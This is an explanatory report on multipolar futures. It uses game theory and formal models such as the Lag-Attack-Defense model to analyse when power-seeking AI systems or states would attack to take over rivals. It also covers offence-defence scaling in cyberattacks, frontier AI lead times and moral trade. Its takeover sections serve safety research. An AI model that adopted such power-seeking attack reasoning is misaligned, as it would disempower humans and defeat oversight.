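# Multipolar Futures: How Powerful Actors with Different Values Trade, Compete and Fight as Technology Advances

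## What a multipolar future is and how values can differ

In a multipolar future, several actors have enough power to shape events, and none can override all the others. The actors may be states, companies, AI systems or, on longer timescales, civilisations around different stars. The term describes only how power is distributed, so such a future can be peaceful or violent, rich or poor.

A multipolar future contrasts with a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (written in 2005, published in 2006) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

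This is much broader than a world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no rival can thwart, or a moral code that spreads because it benefits those who follow it. A singleton can contain a great deal of variety, as a liberal democracy does. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would do better by acting together but each party has reason to go its own way. His first example is arms races, and he also worries about where unguided evolution leads.

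Bostrom returned to the contrast in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), this time for machine intelligence. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes a multipolar scenario as one where no single agent takes over the world, and adds that forecasting such a world also requires information about how the agents interact. Much about a world run by one agency can be predicted from what it wants and what it can do, but several agencies may together produce a result that none of them wanted.

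Scholars of international relations usually reserve "multipolar" for a world of three or more great powers and call a world of two "bipolar". Writers on AI tend to distinguish only between one power and more than one. For example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in their draft *The Polarity Problem*, ask whether a single superintelligence will shape the future or several will, through cooperation or rivalry. The broader usage is more convenient here, so this report counts a world with two powers as multipolar. A world is also multipolar if one power could beat any single rival but not all of them combined.

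### Why one set of models covers such different actors

To model a situation using game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, researchers need to specify only who the players are, what each can do, and how much each values every possible result. In security studies, they have often used it to analyse arms races and nuclear deterrence between states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the method to superintelligence to examine when a state would rather pause than race. It acknowledges that the global stage is multipolar but models only two states, which it justifies on the grounds that very few places have the computing infrastructure and talent needed to build superintelligence. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) starts with one AI facing one human authority, then sketches the more complex case of several AIs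 and several human groups, each with its own interests.

The arithmetic is the same whether a player is a company or a galaxy-spanning civilisation, but the plausible inputs differ. A state is a coalition of people who disagree, and treating it as one player hides their disagreements. AI systems differ from both states and people in how closely their goals can match. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that designers can give two AI agents precisely the same goal, whereas two humans rarely share one exactly.

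### Aligned, indifferent, opposed, destructive

Two actors are aligned when each welcomes the other's success. Teammates who win a prize together or not at all are aligned about that prize. Alignment requires more than wanting the same thing. If two people want a prize that only one can win, their goals are symmetric, in Hammond and colleagues' terms, but not shared. Similar values can also leave people with little to offer each other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether groups with different moral views could reach a very good future, gives the example of Annie and Bob, who agree that worship is what matters but disagree about which deity to worship. No single act of worship serves both, and each would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with the other.

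Indifferent actors do not care how others fare, but they can still gain from trade. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Collectors sell to him because they prefer his money to their coins, and both sides end up better off.

Opposed actors count the other's success as a loss. Animal welfarists who want to reduce wild animal suffering by having fewer wild animals are partly opposed to deep ecologists who want wild nature left intact. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses this pair to show how partly opposed actors can both gain from a compromise. Suppose the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering animals, choose the ones the ecologists care least about (insects that the larger animals do not depend on, for instance), and keep some copies of everything for diversity. The ecologists might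 find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side then gets 60% of what it wants for certain, rather than an expected 50% from a struggle that either is equally likely to win outright. The percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever the two sides' worst losses come from different things. It fails when their objectives are completely opposed, since whatever one side gains the other loses.

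A destructive actor gains by using up or wrecking what others value. Two quite different motives fit this description.

- A *reckless* actor wants the resource and does not care about the damage. A fishing fleet that empties a shared sea has nothing against the other fleets. Bostrom's larger version is a race to colonise space that burns up the resources everyone might have used.
- A *malevolent* actor wants the damage itself. It would turn down the fish if it could have the empty sea.

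A quota, a tax or a share of the proceeds can get the reckless fleet to stop, because it only wants fish, but none of these gives the malevolent actor what it wants. An intermediate case is an indifferent actor that threatens harm to extract payment. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob pays. Bob may end up worse off than if Alice had never existed, even though she has no desire to be cruel.

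### A weight on the other's resources

A single number captures much of this. Suppose an actor's payoff is its own resources plus *w* times the other actor's resources. We call *w* the actor's regard weight, which is 1 for a fully aligned actor, 0 for an indifferent one and −1 for a fully opposed one. Social psychologists study a similar quantity, the weight a person puts on someone else's welfare relative to their own. For example, suppose there are 100 units of resources, of which A holds 60 and B holds 40.

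| Regard weight of both | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 | 60 + 40 = 100 | 40 + 60 = 100 |
| *w* = 0 | 60 | 40 |
| *w* = −1 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 40 − 60 = −20 |

At *w* = 1, each side cares only about the total, not how it is split. At *w* = 0, each side is indifferent to how the other fares but wants a larger share for itself, so they can still conflict. At *w* = −1, each side cares only about the gap between them.

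Now suppose a fight destroys 10 units on each side, leaving A with 50 and B with 30. If the actors are aligned, each one's payoff falls from 100 to 80. If they are indifferent, each loses 10. If they are fully opposed, their payoffs stay at 20 and −20. In general, the two payoffs add up to (1 + *w*) times the total resources, which is zero at *w* = −1 whatever the total. For any weight above −1, a bigger total increases the joint payoff, so partial opposition resembles indifference more than total enmity.

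The number *w* does not capture every difference in values. The two sides' weights can differ, as when one actor cares about another that does not care back. The number is also based only on how much the other side has, regardless of how it uses it. The deep ecologists may not mind the welfarists being rich so long as they spend the money on something else. The scale also excludes an actor that wants everything ruined, itself included, because even at *w* = −1 an actor still wants resources of its own.

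### Three small games

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. It need not be good for anyone. Three standard games show different ways equilibria can go wrong. In every cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and at first both players are indifferent to each other.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, here between two states deciding whether to arm, each does better by arming whatever the other does.

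| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both arm and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each. Hammond and colleagues would call this outcome a conflict even without any fighting. They define conflict as any outcome, among actors with partly overlapping goals, that could be made better for one actor without making another worse off. This includes wars and overfishing that empties the sea.

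In the **stag hunt**, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Neither hunter gains by switching to hare if the other is hunting stag. Doubt can still prevent cooperation, because hunting stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is more than 75% sure that the other will do the same.

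In **chicken**, two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A holds firm** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Again there are two equilibria, and in each of them one driver yields and the other does not. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, so both have a reason to look stubborn, and if both look stubborn for too long they crash.

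The prospects for cooperation depend on which of these games a real situation resembles. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* cites Salib and Goldstein (2025), among others, for the view that many actors will by default face a many-sided prisoner's dilemma, and so end up in conflict unless strong mechanisms for cooperation or trust are in place. That may be right, but it depends on the payoffs, and the paper offers its own general statement about many agents as a conjecture. If the payoffs are those of a stag hunt, reliable information about the other side's intentions could be enough to avoid conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma it would not be enough, because a state that knows for certain its rival will hold back still does better by arming.

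Values also change the games if we treat the numbers in the tables as resources and apply the regard weight *w* to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, once *w* rises above one half, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other side does, so the dilemma disappears. At *w* = −1 both sides arm, but mutual arming and mutual restraint both give a payoff of zero, so by their own values they have lost nothing. Chicken gets worse below *w* = −½, because each driver would rather crash than let the other win, and both hold firm.

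Good will alone does not produce coordination in the stag hunt. Even at *w* = 1 both equilibria survive, and alignment only lowers how confident a hunter must be that the other will hunt stag, from 75% to 37.5%. Hammond and colleagues showed the same thing with two language models whose shared task was to clear the road for emergency vehicles. They trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, against 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers created the mismatch deliberately, used models that are now several generations old, and expect better communication to ease such problems. The experiment is evidence that such failures can happen, but it is little evidence of how often they will. Still, it raises a difficulty for one of Bostrom's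 more hopeful routes to a singleton, in which all advanced cultures count as one agency because they have come to hold the same values. Those cultures would also need to agree on conventions.

### How much is enough

Actors differ in how much they care about others, and also in how much they value additional resources. Preferences are *saturating* if a small amount of resources nearly satisfies them. For example, a group might want a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way and have little use for other galaxies. Preferences are *linear* if every further unit of resources is worth as much as the first. A total utilitarian has linear preferences, because they want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing and could use every galaxy to increase it.

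The regard-weight formula assumes everyone has linear preferences, which is a reasonable starting point but often wrong for people. Someone with saturating preferences may give up most of a large fortune to be guaranteed the rest, while someone with linear preferences will do so only if the guaranteed amount is at least as much as they would expect to keep without the guarantee.

### Two questions for every mechanism

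Powerful actors affect one another through trade, war, threats, races, the depletion of shared resources, selection among values, and the spread of destructive power. For each, we can ask how the outcome depends on whether the actors' values are aligned, indifferent, opposed or destructive. We can also ask which quantity advancing technology changes, and whether it raises or lowers it.

On the second question, deadlier weapons do not necessarily make the world more dangerous. In the game of chicken above, they lower the payoff from a crash. When that payoff is 0, an indifferent driver holds firm only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will yield. When the payoff is −10, the driver needs to be about 92% sure. The deadlier weapon makes holding firm a worse bet, but it also makes a crash much worse for both drivers. For fully opposed drivers the change has no effect, since each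 counts the other's extra loss as a gain that cancels its own.

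## What decides whether power stays divided

Unless its actors unite voluntarily, a divided world stays divided until one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines this advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

An actor that gains such a lead may not use it to take over, since a takeover requires both the ability and the will. From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it did not take over the world. It had few bombs in those years, and its leaders may not have wanted world domination, so it is hard to tell whether it lacked the ability or the will.

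It also needs time, because rivals catch up. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a slow route in which a state with a large enough lead in AI interferes with its adversaries' AI development while it builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. A faster route would be a cyberattack that disables a rival's AI systems within days. A two-month lead might be plenty for the cyberattack but far too short for the industrial build-up.

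### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this comparison into arithmetic. They imagine two AI systems that seek power and can plan for it. The first, the leader, attacks as soon as it can, and the second, the follower, builds a defence as soon as it can. An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has not finished its defence, and it always fails against one that has. The model has four durations:

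- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its own goals and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the follower's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out its attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the follower needs, after its own takeoff, to plan and complete its defence.

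Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader strikes at TT + AT, and the follower's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader takes over if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels and leaves

AT < LT + DT.

A slow takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally, so it helps neither side. Because the follower starts later, it survives only if attacking takes longer than defending by more than its lag behind the leader.

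Bostrom thought the shape of the takeoff mattered. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote his example of a project with a six-month lead. It needs nine months to get from human-level AI to what he calls the crossover point, after which progress is much faster, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, while its rival does not reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thinks this gap in ability gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage. In the simple model the gap makes no difference, because a completed defence stops an attacker of any strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff would matter again if a stronger attacker had a better chance of winning, which seems more realistic. They also assume that both systems take equally long to take off. If safety precautions made the leader's takeoff ten days longer than the follower's,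 its effective lead would shrink by ten days.

### What the numbers imply

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one a normal distribution (a bell curve). The leader wins whenever LT + DT − AT is above zero. If the three durations are independent, this quantity is also normally distributed, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

In the first example, the lag (LT) averages 60 days (the unit does not matter), attack time (AT) 6 and defence time (DT) 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. LT + DT − AT therefore averages 60 + 3 − 6 = 57, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3. Zero is 17 standard deviations below that average, so the probability of a single winner is about 1.

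In the second example, the lag averages 15 days, attack time 30 and defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The lag plus defence time minus attack time therefore averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, with a standard deviation of √19, or about 4.4. The leader wins only if this total is above zero, which is about 2.75 standard deviations above the average and has a probability of about 0.003.

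These results look so certain partly because the assumed spreads are narrow. If the standard deviations of lag and attack time in the second example were 10 instead of 3, the probability of a single winner would be about 0.2.

A cruder method needs only a ranking of the three durations. The authors suppose that someone expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

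| Longest to shortest | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | 0.70 | One winner |
| LT, DT, AT | 0.20 | One winner |
| DT, AT, LT | 0.01 | One winner |
| DT, LT, AT | 0.01 | One winner |
| AT, LT, DT | 0.04 | Depends on the sum |
| AT, DT, LT | 0.04 | Depends on the sum |

The leader wins if either the lag or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time. The first four rows cover these cases and add up to 0.92. The leader's overall chance of winning is at least that high, because it can also win in the last two rows. For instance, if the attack time is 10, the lag 8 and the defence time 5, the attack still comes first, because the lag and the defence time add up to 13. The 0.92 is an illustration, not a forecast, but the authors tentatively argue that both the lag and the defence time are quite likely to exceed the attack time.

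In the model, if better technology speeds up attack and defence in proportion and the lag stays the same, it can turn a divided outcome into a takeover, but never the reverse. In another of the paper's examples, attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50, and the lag is 51, so the follower is ready after 50 + 51 = 101 days and the leader wins by one day. If better technology halves both original times, the attack takes 50 days, the follower needs 25 + 51 = 76, and the leader wins by 26 days. If scarce resources instead make attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the follower is ready after 75 + 51 = 126, so power stays divided.

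### Whether the leader wants to attack and knows that it leads

The simple model makes eight assumptions. Two systems interact once, in fixed roles, and each knows which of them is first. They attack or defend automatically, without knowing what the other has chosen. Outcomes are all-or-nothing, and bargaining cannot prevent the conflict. The model produces a takeover mainly because it assumes that the leader wants to attack and knows it is first.

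When the authors let the leader choose whether to attack, it does so only if the chance of victory is worth the risk of failure, which may bring retaliation or the loss of trade. If failure would have no consequences, the leader attacks whenever it has any chance of success. The follower almost always defends, because being attacked without a defence would be disastrous.

How likely victory must be before the leader attacks depends on its values, which the regard weight *w* from the previous section can represent. Suppose the leader holds 60 units of resources and the follower holds 40. If the leader attacks and wins, it gets all 100 units. If the attack fails, the leader loses 20 and the follower is unharmed.

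| Leader's regard weight | Gain from victory | Leader attacks if its chance of success is |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 | 40 − 40 = 0 | Never high enough |
| *w* = ½ | 40 − 20 = 20 | Above 50% |
| *w* = 0 | 40 | Above 33% |
| *w* = −1 | 40 + 40 = 80 | Above 20% |

If the follower also loses 20 in a failed attack, a fully opposed leader loses nothing overall by trying, because the follower's loss offsets its own. Saturating preferences restrain a leader that already has nearly all it wants, whatever its regard weight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think a divided outcome is safer for humanity, therefore suggest giving AI systems utility functions with an upper limit. An upper limit would not remove the motive for preventive war, which is the leader's fear that the follower will one day overtake it and attack.

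Uncertainty about who is first makes attacking much less attractive. In the first example above, the follower is on average 60 days behind the leader, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. The leader's attack succeeds because it is ready on day 6, and the follower's defence is not ready until day 63. The follower's attack would fail because it would not be ready until day 66, and the leader's defence can be ready on day 3. A system that thinks it is equally likely to be leader or follower therefore has at most an even chance of a successful attack. It would do better to build a defence, because if it is second, it may be disempowered before it can strike.

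Adding rivals has a similar effect, since a takeover requires beating all of them. If a leader had a 92% chance against each of five rivals, and the five contests were independent, it would have about a 66% chance of beating them all. The contests would not be independent if all five rivals ran the same software with the same flaw, which is why the authors want AI systems to differ in their weaknesses.

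They also recommend keeping each system uninformed about its rivals' abilities, so that none is confident enough to attack. This advice depends on the assumption that rivals cannot bargain. If they can bargain, not knowing each other's strength may cause a war.

A reader commenting on *The polarity problem* suggests that if AI systems could make agreements they were unable to break, several of them might act as one, pursuing a compromise among their goals. The same reader expects more realistic models to favour the leader more, because it could use its information and resources in many ways besides a single attack or defence. The reader does not model this, but it seems unlikely that a leader would have only those two options.

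### How the offence-defence balance changes with investment

If defending takes longer than attacking, the leader wins even with no lag at all. The offence-defence balance therefore matters a great deal, and it can change as both sides invest more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show this with a model of zero days, which are software flaws that the software's developers and users do not know about. Suppose that a system has *N* flaws, and that the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, each at random. The defender patches what it finds. The expected number of flaws left for the attacker to exploit is

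*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*,

where neither *A* nor *D* can exceed *N*. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same flaw, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found half the flaws, further effort by both sides starts to help the defender. The attacker also benefits from a lead. If it finds eight flaws while the defender finds four, it can expect 4.8 zero days, twice as many as if both had found four.

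The turning point comes much later when the attacker needs only one flaw. If each side finds nine of the ten flaws, the defender has missed one, and the attacker has a 90% chance of having found it. The defender therefore has to fix nearly all the flaws, and fix them faster than new software adds more.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. When armies are small, an attacker can mass its troops against a thin stretch of the front. When armies are large, the defender can fill the whole front, and attackers traditionally need about three times the defender's strength at the point where they break through. The pattern holds if fully covering a point stops attacks there, the defender has gaps at first but can eventually cover every point, and stopping the attack at every point defeats it.

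Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions. If firing one interceptor at each missile stops 90% of the missiles, an attack with ten missiles produces one hit on average, and an attack with a thousand produces a hundred. Enough interceptors to block every path would get in one another's way. The two authors leave the answer open for drone swarms, which can hover and coordinate.

They were also unsure whether automated tools for finding flaws would help attackers or defenders more. Such tools increase both sides' effort, which at first helps attackers. But if both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps defenders.

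More recent evidence shows defenders making heavy use of AI. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026. That is more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find software flaws on its own. Anthropic's partners used the model to find and fix flaws before its public release, which is close to the head start for defenders that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend. But the count does not measure how many flaws remain, and publishing a flaw also gives attackers information they can use against systems whose owners are slow to patch.

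*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on weakly defended organisations and points out that attackers already have more vulnerabilities available than they can exploit. If AI supplies the missing capacity, these organisations could suffer more attacks even while the best-defended companies and states become harder to break into. The best-defended matter most to whether power stays divided, because a takeover has to overcome them too.

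### How long leads last today

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests of language models into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. These figures are for individual models, so a company that overtakes its own earlier model may keep the lead for longer than they suggest.

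Open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, are close behind the frontier. In May 2026 Epoch AI put their average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag between countries is longer. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

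These estimates of the lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen, and concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that tests could overstate the gap if the outside companies that host open models for testing run them badly.

A lag measured in months can also understate the gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it in June 2026, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

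If these lags carried over to more powerful systems, a leader would have a few weeks or months, plus the time its rival needs for defence, to complete an attack. That is enough for a cyberattack that takes days, but not for an industrial build-up that takes years. However, the lags are measured mostly on released models, and a developer may have a much stronger one that it has not released.

### Whether automated research could stretch a short lead

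Many arguments that a small lead could become decisive rely on AI doing AI research. Suppose the leader is two months ahead when its systems become good enough to double the speed of its research. Over the next two months, the follower makes two months of progress and reaches the same point, but the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in four months, so its lead has doubled. If each improvement speeds up the next, the gap in ability keeps growing.

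Automated research widens the gap in ability between leader and follower, but it does not lengthen the lag in calendar time. A follower that starts two months behind on the same path stays two months behind, however fast both are moving. To lengthen the lag, the leader must also slow the follower down, for example by sabotage or by buying up scarce chips. The follower can shorten it by copying the leader's methods. In the simple Lag-Attack-Defense model, automated research therefore helps the leader mainly by shortening the time an attack takes. If relative strength affects who wins, the growing gap in ability also helps the leader.

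Some recent evidence is consistent with leads becoming more valuable. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year on the index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so a month of frontier progress now adds nearly twice as many points. Open models' four-month lag in 2026 is also slightly longer than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points. But a one-month difference between two estimates is weak evidence of a trend. The acceleration also roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, so it could have come from those changes rather than from AI automating research.

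The rapid turnover at the top, however, is evidence against compounding leads. If leads were already compounding, leading models should be getting harder to displace, but they have been easier to displace since GPT-4. This is a limited test, because most of the record comes from years when people still did most of the research. Physical constraints also limit how fast a lead can grow. Training runs, chip factories and power stations take months or years, and producing research ideas twice as fast does not make construction twice as fast. On balance, the evidence counts against the claim that leads are already compounding, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if AI systems did nearly all the research.

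### The second transition

Even if the arrival of superintelligence leaves power divided, a later technology could unify it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this a second transition. For instance, the first superintelligent systems might be emulations (fast software copies of human brains) that then invent a self-improving AI. A breakthrough in nanotechnology or an unforeseen weapon might have the same effect.

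Bostrom imagines two projects that become superintelligent a few days apart. The gap is too small for either to dominate at first. But their research runs thousands or even millions of times faster than human research, so the next breakthrough might take only days or hours, and a lead of a few days could be decisive.

He adds that this effect would disappear if technology also spread faster between the rivals, for example through espionage. The Lag-Attack-Defense model shows why. In the second example above, the average attack takes 27 days longer than the average defence, and the follower survives a 15-day lag. If attack and defence both become ten times faster, the difference falls to 2.7 days, and the follower no longer survives a 15-day lag. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, to 1.5 days, the follower survives again.

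A single takeover during any such transition would end the division of power if the winner could then hold on to it. If each transition carried an independent 10% chance of a takeover, a number invented for illustration, the world would have about a 35% chance of still being divided after ten of them. The true chance per transition could fall over time as defenders fix more of their weaknesses. There may also be only a limited number of large discoveries to make, in which case a world still divided after the last one would no longer face this danger.

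## How capability changes the value of a share, and what trade can recover

While power stays divided, each actor controls only part of the world's resources and has to accept what the others do with the rest. Better technology changes how much an actor can get from its own part. It may also widen the gap between how the others use theirs and what the actor would want. Trade can recover some of the loss, but how much depends largely on whether preferences are saturating or linear.

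### Agreement that depends on weak technology

People with very different moral views agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Health and wealth help with almost any purpose, so people can agree on them even when their purposes are quite different. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, predicts that this agreement will break down as technology advances.

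Their example uses two theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonism counts only how pleasant or unpleasant the life feels, while the preference-satisfaction theory counts how far people get what they want. Physical health has no value in itself under either theory, but illness usually causes pain and frustrates people's plans, so curing disease is good under both. With much better technology, someone could design a life purely for pleasure. That life might be uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which would be a poor outcome under the preference theory.

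A toy calculation shows how fast hedonism and the preference theory can diverge as resources grow. Suppose the first 10 units of resources go on health, which is equally valuable under both theories, and every further unit goes on something valuable under only one of them. A hedonist with 12 units spends 10 on health and 2 on bliss. By the preference theory, this achieves 10 out of a possible 12, or 83%. A hedonist with 1,000 units still spends only 10 on things that are valuable under both theories, and so achieves 10 out of a possible 1,000, or 1%.

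People's values may also diverge. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after 10 metres, but not after 100 miles. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, and if people could redesign their own minds, their values could develop in many more directions.

Some of today's agreement also comes from social pressure. In 1890, after the US federal government pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. An actor that no longer needed its neighbours' trade or goodwill would have less reason to conform.

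### Whether better reasoning would bring values together

Others hope instead that AI will help people reason their way to the same values. Many moral disputes arise from disagreements about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, or from mistakes that people would admit once someone pointed them out. AI advisers could help with both. If everyone converged, it would matter much less who controlled which resources.

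Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AI could remove many errors, but they doubt that convergence would follow. People can reason flawlessly from different starting points and reach different conclusions. They may also choose not to act on the conclusions they would reach. Most people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers.

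Their broader argument is a dilemma about whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, they may be so alien that people avoid learning them or ignore them. If they don't, nothing leads people who start with different views to agree. Even two people who want to maximize total pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

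The dilemma is a good reason not to count on convergence, but it does not show that values will end up far apart. Its second half is strongest for people who think almost all possible value lies in a few very specific uses of resources. For people with less exacting preferences, roughly similar values may be close enough.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find both broad convergence and almost no convergence more plausible than the common expectation that, on reflection, humans would agree with one another while AIs or aliens would disagree with them. Shared human preferences seem too vague to single out one ideal future, and anything strong enough to bring all humans to agree, such as a decisive argument, might well persuade AIs too. If they are right, an actor has less reason than it might think to prefer losing resources to a human rival rather than to an AI.

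### What half the resources are worth

Suppose actors' values do remain different, and an actor gets only half the resources it might have had. A simple formula for saturating preferences gives an actor with *R* units of resources a payoff of *R*/(*R* + 1), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. An actor with linear preferences gets a payoff of *R*.

| Resources | Saturating payoff | Payoff with half | Saturating actor's loss | Linear actor's loss |
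|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | Half |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.076 | Half |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.010 | Half |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | Half |

As technology multiplies what resources can do, the saturating actor soon loses almost nothing by sharing and has less and less reason to gamble. With 10 units at stake, it would give up a guaranteed half for a chance at everything only if that chance were above about 92%. With 10,000 units, the chance would have to be above 99.99%. A linear actor would take the gamble at any chance above 50%, however rich the world becomes.

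Some actors might be even harder to satisfy. Brian Tomasik, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on compromise, imagines one that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would be worth only a quarter as much to this actor as all of it, so it would gamble on getting everything rather than accept half if its chance of winning were above 25%. He thinks such actors are rare.

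Wealth has a second effect, which works in the other direction. Most people have several preferences, and as they get richer, their spending shifts to whichever preference saturates last. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) models a person who gets √*x* units of utility from spending *x* dollars on basics such as food and shelter, and 0.025 units from each dollar spent on simulated copies of themselves. This person spends the first $400 on basics. At that point, another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√400) = 0.025 units, the same as a dollar of copies, so all further money goes on copies.

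Halving this person's budget has very different effects at different levels of wealth:

| Budget | Payoff | Payoff with half | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 20 | 14.1 | 29% |
| $10,000 | 260 | 135 | 48% |
| $1 million | 25,010 | 12,510 | 50% |

The person has the same tastes in every row, but at $1 million behaves almost exactly like a linear actor. Even a weak linear preference eventually dominates as wealth grows, so wealth makes an actor easier to satisfy only if all its preferences saturate.

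Some people find this shift in spending reassuring because selfish wants tend to saturate quickly and altruistic ones slowly, so very rich people might end up spending nearly everything on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that spending will move to the slowest-saturating preferences but doubt that these will all be altruistic. For example, someone might want to own galaxies as collector's items or have ever more shrines to themselves.

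So far, great wealth has not made people strikingly generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that would yield $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as weak evidence, and we can infer little from it about people millions of times richer.

An actor might also want to own more than its rivals, such as a larger collection of galaxies. Growth that leaves relative positions unchanged does not satisfy this preference. In the terms used earlier, the actor's regard weight is close to −1.

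### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade that becomes possible because the parties' moral views differ. In its first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul thinks animals have no moral importance, but he would not find it hard to give up meat. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty, but not enough to give 1% of her income for that reason alone. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give the 1%, and each thinks the world is better as a result.

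Trade can work even between people who are directly opposed on an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a group that campaigns for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like.

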